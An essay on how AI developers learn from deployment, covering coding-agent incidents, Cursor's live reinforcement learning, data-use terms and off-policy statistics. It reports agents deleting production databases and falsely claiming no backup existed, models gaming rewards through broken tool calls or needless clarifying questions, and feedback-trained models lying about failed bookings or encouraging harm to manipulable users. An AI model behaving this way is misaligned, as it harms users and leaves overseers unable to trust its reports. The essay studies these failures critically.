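# AI deployment as data collection and the incentive to allow use in untested conditions

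## Testing a system, releasing it and learning from its use

Companies that build AI systems collect data by releasing them. People who rate an answer, undo an edit or let a software agent finish a job leave records, and developers increasingly train later versions on those records. This gives developers a reason to allow use in conditions where nobody has yet shown that the system works, because their existing data covers those conditions worst. Machine learning researchers have long studied the dangers of learning by trial. The problem also concerns economics and regulation, since the developer gets the data while other people may bear the damage.

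Suppose a company makes a coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads code, edits it and runs commands with little supervision. The company has tested the agent on small software projects, where the worst result was a broken program that an engineer could restore in a minute. Customers now want the agent to change live databases that hold real orders and accounts. Allowing this would bring in revenue and produce records of the agent working on large, messy, real data. The company has almost no such records. But the agent might eventually delete something that a customer cannot recover.

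Agents have already done this. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The harm was smaller than the first accounts suggested. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the database belonged to a demo app, and a backup existed although the agent had reported that there was none. The user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, still lost about 100 hours of work. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task at a rental management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours and affected the platform's customers. Three months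 later, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

Three incidents do not give a failure rate, because the number of database changes that went well is missing. A company would want to know that number before deciding whether to grant the permission, but granting it is the easiest way to find out.

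### The basic terms

The agent in the example was validated on small repositories. A system's validated regime is the set of tasks, users, permissions and surroundings in which someone has tested it and found it acceptable. A change in any of these can take the system outside its regime. The agent would be outside its regime if it did the same task in a much larger repository, or if a novice who cannot tell a safe command from a destructive one used it in the same repository.

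Deployment means letting a system act for real users or in the real world, including inside the company that built it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets a similarly low threshold, starting the post-deployment period once a system is in "at least partial working operation". Deployment includes a pilot with twenty customers, or a company's engineers using its agent on the company's own code.

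Each task the agent carries out leaves a trajectory, a step-by-step record of what it observed and did, including the request, the files it opened, the commands it ran and the errors that came back. Developers can use trajectories to train models, and *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, surveys several ways to use them. SWE-Gym has a strong model perform coding tasks and trains smaller models to imitate the recorded runs. SWE-Exp extracts lessons from both successful and failed runs and stores them for an agent to consult later. Failed runs are therefore worth keeping, and a developer whose test tasks have become easy for the agent will have too few of them.

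A developer cannot tell from a trajectory alone whether the work was good. The developer also needs a feedback signal, which is anything in user behaviour that can be turned into a training score, such as a rating, a kept edit or a complaint. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists signals that ordinary business already produces: whether the customer accepted the proposed solution, whether a worker had to edit the draft before sending it, and whether the product passed its compliance checks. These signals are easy to collect but can mislead. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a scoring model from about 186,000 instances of real user feedback, found that users often respond negatively even when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. A user whose agent declines to wipe a database table may also complain, and a score based only on the complaint would count the refusal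 as a failure.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal description. A developer trains a model on examples drawn from one distribution, *p*₀, and deploys it on another, *p*\*. The developer wants the model to do well on *p*\* and, where it does badly, to recognise this and act cautiously or ask for help. The second aim is often harder. The paper's example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs very poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in its errors.

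If the developer can estimate how common each input *x* is in both testing and use, it can partly correct for the difference by weighting each old example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that cases rare in testing but common in use count for more. However, according to Amodei and colleagues, the variance of the resulting estimate grows very large, or infinite, unless the two distributions are close together. If no test involved a live database, the developer has no examples of that kind to weight. The method also assumes that the right output for a given input is the same in both settings, which they call a very strong and untestable assumption. It can fail if an agent sees the same text on its screen in a test copy of a database as in production, because a command to delete every row may be correct in the copy and disastrous in production.

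For coding agents, the shift has several sources besides the size of the job. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) lists ways in which a production agent differs from the simplified one that researchers usually train. The production agent compresses its own history to fit a limited memory, works behind permission and sandbox layers (a sandbox is a sealed-off area where commands can't harm anything outside it), retries failed steps and hands work to copies of itself. The user is another source of the shift. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company behind the coding tool Cursor write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the user who directs the agent, and they give this as a main advantage of training on live use.

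### Two kinds of exploration

Exploration means trying actions or conditions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. In machine learning, the word usually refers to the system's own choices. Amodei and colleagues describe it as taking "actions that don't seem ideal given current information" because they help the system learn about its environment. In one common method, epsilon-greedy, the system usually takes the best action it knows but takes a random one with some small probability ε. A wrong action may only lose a few points in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Many researchers therefore study safe exploration, which means exploring while keeping harmful outcomes below a stated limit.

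A developer can also explore by admitting new users, tasks, tools or permissions. This needs no randomness in the model, because the novelty comes from outside it. Suppose the coding agent always gave the same response to the same input and never tried anything for the sake of learning. Once its developer gave it access to live databases, it would still encounter table layouts, half-finished migrations and impatient administrators that appeared in none of its tests, and its trajectories would contain information the developer did not have.

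The main concern here is exploration by the developer, in which people make the choice instead of the system. When an algorithm picks an uncertain action, engineers can at least write a limit into the algorithm. Amodei and colleagues observe that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, as with a helicopter programmed to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. When a company opens a new market or adds a tool, people make the choice in a product meeting, where they also consider price and competition. They may not call it exploration or even intend to learn anything. A company may grant database access purely for the revenue and still collect the trajectories, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell how much the data influenced the decision.

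Sometimes a system's use expands into new conditions with hardly any identifiable decision to allow it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unattended work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. Still, the agent's permissions had widened as individual users chose a setting that Anthropic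 had provided.

### Three uses of the data

A developer can use deployment records to train the model, measure how safe the system is, and improve the safeguards around it. The same log file may serve all three purposes, which makes it easy to defend one with arguments that support another.

Training is the most demanding use of deployment data, and researchers openly argue for it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on real conversations and predicts major further gains from continually updating a model on data from its own users. Cursor already does something close to this. The data should be on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version of the model the developer is now training, so old logs are a poor substitute for data from current users.

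A system can also learn from use without any change to its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Tablan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and gave an agent an external memory, where it wrote a short rule after each task. They tested it on 97 customer-service tasks for a bank, with four attempts at each. The comparison agent could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts. When told only whether each attempt had succeeded, the agent with memory reached 1.6 times the comparison agent's success rate. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it reached 2.6 times that rate and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent never solved. On a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The customers were simulated and the verdicts were always accurate, so real feedback would probably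 improve performance less. Tablan and colleagues say that every weight update requires a new round of safety evaluation. The result matters for the idea of a validated regime because an agent that learns through its memory can change its behaviour without any event that would prompt such an evaluation.

Measurement has lower data requirements. The developer wants to know how often the system fails and in what circumstances, and a representative sample is enough. Rao and colleagues explain why laboratory tests alone cannot answer these questions. Controlled environments leave out the variety of real interactions, the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions, and some models have been found to detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Anthropic's study of autonomy is an example of measurement in use. It classed 0.8% of a sample of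 998,481 actions by agents using Anthropic's models, or roughly 8,000, as apparently irreversible. The figure is rough because a model did the classifying and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. A laboratory test could not have produced it, because it depends on what customers chose to ask for.

A company may need only one bad incident to improve its safeguards. After Lemkin's data was deleted, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating development databases from production ones, Tom's Hardware reported. Until then, a single database had served for preview, testing and live use. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now edit the development database and read a copy of the production one, but cannot modify production directly. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one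 when the user publishes the app, after a check for possible data loss and a request for the user's approval. The redesign did not require retraining the model or collecting many trajectories. Arguably, Replit could have made it before the incident, since keeping test and production databases separate is a long-standing practice in software.

A developer may have good reason to allow use in untested conditions for one purpose but not for another. The maker of the coding agent might let a few dozen informed customers, all with working backups, try it on live databases to estimate its failure rate. That purpose would justify giving a small group access for a limited time, but not opening the feature to everyone to collect more training examples. Training can even make the estimate out of date, since a failure rate applies only to the version tested and the next version must be tested separately.

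Terms of service also partly separate these uses. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* told users that their data, including coding sessions, could help improve the model and strengthen safeguards against scams and abuse. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) noted that the change replaced opt-in with opt-out. Under the wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, Anthropic may train on material flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out, for purposes such as detecting harmful content. A user can therefore refuse the general use and still contribute to the protective one, though the protective use is also a kind of training.

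### Who decides

Developers have a serious argument for learning by release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* holds that AI advances through a series of increasingly useful systems, and that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from real use of the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress came instead in one sudden jump, lessons from today's products would be worth much less, and OpenAI acknowledges that people who expected a jump saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback. Even on OpenAI's assumptions, the argument supports some exposure but doesn't establish how much. The document also accepts that riskier models may need to be restricted to constrained environments or a limited set of trusted users.

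Before the present generation of AI existed, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed treating the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) adapts the ethics of medical trials to such experiments. Medical trials rely on individual informed consent, which is difficult to apply here because the people affected are hard to identify in advance and nobody can inform them of risks that are not yet known. A renter whose booking was lost in the PocketOS outage, for example, had probably never heard of the agent that deleted it. In place of individual consent, van de Poel sets out sixteen conditions, including that there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge and that democratically legitimised bodies have approved the experiment.

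The maker of the coding agent, as described, has met neither condition. It has not ruled out learning what it wants to know from copies of databases, simulated customers or an agent that only proposes changes, and only the company itself has approved the experiment. Can a developer get the data without exposing people to the untested system? If some of the data requires exposing them, who should decide how much exposure is acceptable?

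## How user interactions become training updates

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on programmers' interactions with it. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), records how users respond, turns the responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it. Someone who programs all day may therefore use two versions of Composer without choosing either.

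### The five-hour cycle

Software inside the editor first records what users do after each response. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from interactions with the current checkpoint, and its servers convert them into reward scores. The full scoring rule is secret. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward signal. Jackson and colleagues disclose that part of the signal depends on the edits the model makes.

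Cursor then calculates how to change the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Because the new version may be worse in unexpected ways, the company tests it on its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Tablan and colleagues call for safety evaluation after every weight update, and on a five-hour schedule most of that evaluation has to be automatic.

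Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit while the programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The designers can award 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

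0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is better than nothing exactly when *p* is above 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Almost all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

The update itself relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem. Let *θ* stand for the model's weights, *π* for the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R* for the reward and *J* for the average reward. Then

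∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)].

The left side is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward. The right side is an average that the developer can estimate from records of what the model did and whether the user accepted it. But the average is over actions taken by the model with its current weights, so after one update the old records come from a different model.

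The method therefore needs on-policy data, which requires continued deployment when the feedback comes from real people. Although Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, Cursor still has to put each new checkpoint in front of users and wait 1.5 to 2 hours for the responses before taking the next step. A developer can reuse older records by weighting each one by how much more or less likely the new model is to take the same action. Like the similar correction for distribution shift, this becomes unreliable as the new model moves away from the old one. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

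Live training is also inefficient. In a simulation, the developer can have the model try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains in the Sequoia Capital interview. With a live user, the model gets one attempt, and a bad one affects a real person. Cassano says that Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation first. People will not use a bad model, so it would produce no feedback. The need for feedback gives the developer a commercial reason to test before release, but only to the standard users will tolerate, and they may tolerate a coding agent that is pleasant to work with and very occasionally destroys a database.

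Other companies put more steps between training and the customer. GitHub, which trains models to suggest edits in its Copilot assistant, produces dozens of candidate models a month and puts each through offline tests, use by its own staff and then a live comparison. Cursor expects its training cycle to change as tasks get longer. It now receives feedback within an hour of a suggested edit, but users of background agents may return only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a finished job. The agent could also do damage for hours before the feedback arrives.

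### What the Composer results measure

Cursor ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the outcomes. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

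The missing definition matters because measurement choices can change the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects. It compared agents' code with human code in 88 analyses that differed only in reasonable choices, such as whether to count lines or whole contributions. For the autonomous agent Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed its code sooner than human code. Only 3 of the 22 did after the researchers allowed for lines in one project tending to change together. For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choices altered the size of the difference but almost never its direction. Cursor's figure avoids some of these problems because it compares two versions of one product, but a 2.28% change is small enough for the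 definition to matter.

Even a precise figure would miss a lot. A programmer can keep an edit that contains a security hole, or keep one because nobody read it. The three measures are also almost useless for detecting rare disasters. If a new checkpoint deleted a customer's data once in a million tasks instead of once in ten million, edit persistence and follow-up messages would look the same.

### Two rewards that went wrong

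Training by reward can produce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

Composer often has to call tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid calls, presumably because they looked useless as data, and Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and that Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. A real attempt then gets an average reward of −0.4, while a broken call gets no penalty because the pipeline discards it. Training therefore made real attempts at such tasks less likely without discouraging broken calls, so the share of broken calls grew. This explanation doesn't require any intention, although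 Jackson and colleagues write that Composer emitted broken calls "deliberately". Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of attempting risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it had not written. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Tab's reward is deliberately zero when it does nothing, since that barely inconveniences the programmer, but a similar exemption in Composer's reward let the agent avoid its work.

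A clarifying question is harder to correct than a broken tool call because it is often the right response. The owner of a live database would want an agent to ask before deleting a table. Agents may ask too rarely overall. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them, and found that Anthropic's Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Cursor changed its reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but a stable rate does not show that the remaining questions come at the right moments.

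### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users are trying to get work done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model.

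There is some evidence for this. Cassano says models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there, a problem that real environments avoid. Users of coding agents also give frequent feedback. In the SWE-chat sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work in about half of all turns, even when the agent was writing nearly all the code. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, compared training on live feedback with training on a learned reward model, which predicts that feedback. Live feedback raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% for the reward model. Because these measures count what users watched, they could not reveal a harm that kept people watching.

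The argument depends on the reward matching what users want, and in both of Cursor's failures it did not. Cursor noticed the excess of clarifying questions through its own monitoring, which depended on engineers tracking the right metric. User complaints are useful only if users can see the problem.

Users often can't spot security holes in code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic code scanner on projects before and after each change. When agents wrote more than 99% of the code, a style known as vibe coding, each 1,000 lines introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities, compared with 0.15 when person and agent wrote the code together and 0.12 when the person wrote it alone. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's output in vibe-coding sessions but only 55.9% in collaborative ones. Code can therefore be both less secure and more likely to be kept, and a reward for kept edits would favour such code. Vibe coding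 may not have caused the extra vulnerabilities, since vibe coders may have chosen different kinds of projects and the scanner does not catch everything.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on feedback from users it can mislead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. The conversations started from 128,000 different situations, which covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice on a risky action and political questions. After each round, the researchers labeled conversations good or bad based on the user's reaction, trained the model on those labels and repeated the process with the new model.

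Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking conversations most resemble Composer's situation because the assistant used a booking tool whose output the user could not see. The tool returned an error, and users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted this. The trained model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

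The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from details of their background and gave them harmful answers, while it treated everyone else properly. The character descriptions included hints that gameable users were gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints. On standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, which measure average behaviour, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. A regression test like the one Cursor runs before each release could also miss a harm that affected few enough users.

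Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harm but could improve benchmark scores. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful after feedback training.

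All of these users were simulated, and all gave gameable feedback except in the 2% experiments. Williams and colleagues call the action-advice set-up unrealistic. The experiments show that ordinary training can find and exploit a weakness in feedback if one exists, but they cannot show how common such weaknesses are among real users.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to win more "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users attach to about one message in a thousand. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. A moderate weight on the Love reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a stronger weight raised it by 28%. The model became more cheerful, but it also began to say goodbye too often, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. In the version with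 the stronger weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said it repeatedly to a confused user. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

Feedback from real users did not reveal this reward hack. The model version that hacked most visibly received the most hearts, and Han and colleagues found the problem by reading its responses. As in *WildReward*, the feedback also penalized some appropriate refusals, and they used a separate safety reward to offset this.

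*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, concludes that models that predict user signals are unsuitable as a direct target for live reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to a question the model asks early in a chat, so the predicted reward favoured long answers over questions. Composer had the opposite problem, because asking questions avoided the penalty. Users also tend to approve at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so the reward recreated the kind of sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Meta's team now uses these signals only as an additional score for ranking candidate responses.

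Users sometimes welcome harmful responses at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than usual. The study mostly measured potential for harm, and people who submit ratings may differ from other users. It also found about 50 instances in which people had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these people regretted it immediately, though they would have rated the conversation a success before sending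 the message.

Cursor's argument therefore works best for failures that users notice quickly and dislike, such as repeated broken tool calls. Coding probably has more of these failures than therapy or companionship, because users can easily tell when a program does not run. But coding agents can also misreport their work. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research organisation Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The feedback signal rewards such reports when users believe them.

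### How developers get access to the data

AI developers usually obtain interaction data through their terms of service. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its models on the interactions of individual Copilot users unless they opt out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, the change applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and covers prompts, outputs, code snippets and their context. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that the data also includes filenames and repository structure. GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training. GitHub does not train on private code it only stores, but if someone uses Copilot while working on that code, the snippets in the exchange can enter the training data.

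GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise plans from training, as customers on those plans have separate data protection agreements. Many of the largest live systems belong to organisations, so the default brings in hobby projects and freelance work more easily than the databases a coding agent most needs to practise on. A developer can get around this by using data from its own staff. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, told users that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates.

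Anthropic similarly distinguishes between consumers and businesses. Its current consumer policy, in force since October 2025, covers the Free, Pro and Max plans and the use of Claude Code through them. Anthropic says it may train on this data "if you choose to allow us to", though this is the opt-out setting that Wheeler noted. It keeps the data of users who allow training for up to five years and that of other users for 30 days. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions* notes that if users rate a conversation, even with a thumbs-down to complain about an answer, Anthropic can train on it despite their having opted out.

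Anthropic was late to adopt this policy. heise online's *Opt-out required* noted that the company had until then set itself apart from its competitors by not training on users' chats. By 2025, OpenAI was already training on individual ChatGPT users' conversations by default, with a setting to turn this off. It excluded business customers' data unless they agreed to share it.

All these settings control only what happens to the records. A user who opts out can still receive a newly trained checkpoint and suffer from its mistakes, though the developer learns less from those mistakes. The settings also give a choice only to the account holder, although a freelancer's prompts may contain a client's code.

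Open-source software can let people train an agent on their own interactions without a company's involvement. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent on whatever follows each of its actions, such as the user's reply or an error message. A second model uses this to rate the action as good, bad or neutral. If the user has written something like "you should have checked the file first", the second model also extracts a hint about what to change. In tests with three simulated users who shared one model, the agent adapted to their preferences in about 10 sessions on average. According to the project page, people can protect their privacy by running the whole system on their own machines and keeping their data there.

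Keeping the data private does not make the updates safe. The system's main components serve the model, connect it to its environment, judge its actions and train it. None of them runs regression tests like the ones Cursor runs before release. One simulated user was a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written. The agent learned to provide this, which counted as an improvement based on the student's feedback, without any input from the teacher who would have to mark the homework.

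## Why untested conditions yield the most informative data

Coverage is the extent to which existing data includes the situations and actions someone wants to draw conclusions about. The maker of the coding agent might have millions of trajectories from small repositories and still have no coverage of live databases. Statisticians have worked out how much one can learn about a system from the records of another that behaves differently. Their results explain why a developer can learn more from a few records of a new kind than from many of the old kind.

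### Estimating a new version from old records

Suppose the developer wants to know how well a new version of the agent would perform and has only logs from the old version. Each record *i* contains a situation *s*, the action *a* that the old version took, and the reward *r* that followed. The developer also knows how likely each version is to take that action. With *n* records, the standard estimate of the new version's average reward is

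V = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ × *π*new(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) / *π*old(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ).

The importance weight is the new version's probability of taking an action divided by the old version's. If the new version takes an action twice as often as the old one did, each record of that action counts double. For the estimate to be right on average, the old version must have had some chance of taking every action that the new version might take (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020, *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*).

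The estimate can meet this condition and still be very imprecise. Suppose the agent can change a database table either by editing it in place or by building a corrected copy and switching over. The new version always edits in place, while the old version did so with probability *b*. Records of in-place edits then get a weight of 1/*b*, and all other records get a weight of zero. If in-place edits succeed with probability *q*, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the variance of each record's contribution is

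*q*/*b* − *q*².

As *b* shrinks, the variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/*b*. With a success rate of 90% and 10,000 records, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is 1 percentage point when *b* is 50%, 9 points when it is 1%, and 30 points when it is 0.1%. In the last case, only about ten of the 10,000 records show the action. The developer can reduce this error by predicting outcomes with a separate model and using the logs to correct its predictions. But *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a formula in which even a perfect prediction leaves a variance term equal to the outcome's natural variance divided by the old probability.

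When *b* is zero, the logs contain no in-place edits, so the estimate is zero whether such edits always succeed or always destroy the table. More logs of the same kind will not change the estimate.

This error can make a bad system look good. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), in which a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, has a true average reward of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. Suppose the bad policy spends 60% of its time on actions that never appear in the logs, each of which would earn −1. The estimate leaves out that −0.6, so the bad policy also appears to average −0.1. The two estimates would still match even with unlimited data from the old system.

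Any conclusion about the missing actions must therefore rest on an assumption. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three approaches: forbid the missing actions, guess their rewards from similar cases, or consider only policies that seldom take them. Guessing works only if the cases really are similar, and the other two approaches mostly avoid the need to estimate those rewards. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that dropping the uncovered cases doesn't help someone who wants to know about them.

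### From unseen actions to unseen conditions

The same argument applies to conditions. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, study how to use data from one population to make a decision about another, as when doctors want to apply a trial's result to patients unlike those in the trial. They multiply the importance weight by the correction for distribution shift described earlier, which is how common each situation is in the new population divided by how common it is in the old one. Their guarantees require both the weight and the correction to stay below fixed limits, and the smallest error any standard method can achieve grows with the squares of both.

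When an action and a condition are both rare, records of the two together are even rarer. If one in 1,000 old tasks involved a live database, and the old version edited tables in place in one task in 100 whether or not the database was live, only one record in 100,000 would show an in-place edit of a live database.

Randomizing an agent's choices can provide data on actions missing from the existing data, but it cannot produce a live database with ten years of orders. Someone has to give the agent access to one or build a convincing imitation.

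Training data from new conditions can improve a robot's performance more than extra data from familiar ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments for which researchers collected over 40,000 human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The robots did steadily better in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects as the researchers added environments and objects to the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping, and the researchers recommend about 50 for each setting. With 32 environments and a different object in each, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places. The researchers recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, so they could gather data in new conditions without letting an untested robot act there.

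A deployed fleet encounters new conditions without anyone arranging them. According to *Learning while Deploying* (2026), these include rare failures and variations that fixed sets of demonstrations cannot fully capture. In the paper, 16 two-armed robots performed eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and learned from their own work and from human corrections. Their average success rate reached 95%, and they improved most on long tasks of three to five minutes.

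### What 1,000 trials buy

Suppose the coding agent has done a familiar task 100,000 times and failed 50 times, a failure rate of 0.05%. The standard error of that rate is about 0.0071 percentage points. Another 1,000 trials would reduce the standard error to about 0.0070 and probably change the estimated rate by less than 0.001 percentage points. On average, those trials would produce about 0.5 failures.

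Now suppose the developer lets the agent work in an untested condition where the true failure rate is 2%. Beforehand, the developer could not have ruled out 0.1% or 20%. After 1,000 trials and about 20 failures, it has its first usable estimate, roughly 1% to 3%. That is 40 times as many failures as in the same number of trials in the tested condition, but the developer can now use the estimate to decide whether to continue.

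Information and harm rise together in untested conditions because both come from failures the developer could not predict. If the developer had already known that the failure rate was 2%, another 1,000 trials would still have caused about 20 failures but taught it very little about the rate. Untested conditions tend to be both uncertain and dangerous because nobody has yet found or fixed the faults that appear there.

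The first few trials are the most informative. The first 100 trials in the untested condition produce about two failures and bring the standard error down to 1.4 percentage points. The last 100 also produce about two failures but reduce the standard error only from 0.47 points to 0.44. A developer that only wants to measure the failure rate can therefore stop early. Training requires more exposure because each new version of the model needs fresh on-policy data.

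Training also works best when the agent fails often. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, studied coding agents that attempt each task several times and receive a reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt. The training method compares attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *N* attempts include both outcomes is

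1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

which is highest when *p* is 50%. With eight attempts, a failure rate of 0.05% produces a useful group 0.4% of the time, a rate of 2% does so 15% of the time, and a rate of 50% does so 99% of the time. By this measure, the best conditions for training are those in which the agent fails half the time, which few customers would accept. A live user normally gives the agent only one attempt, but the developer still needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn which behaviour works better.

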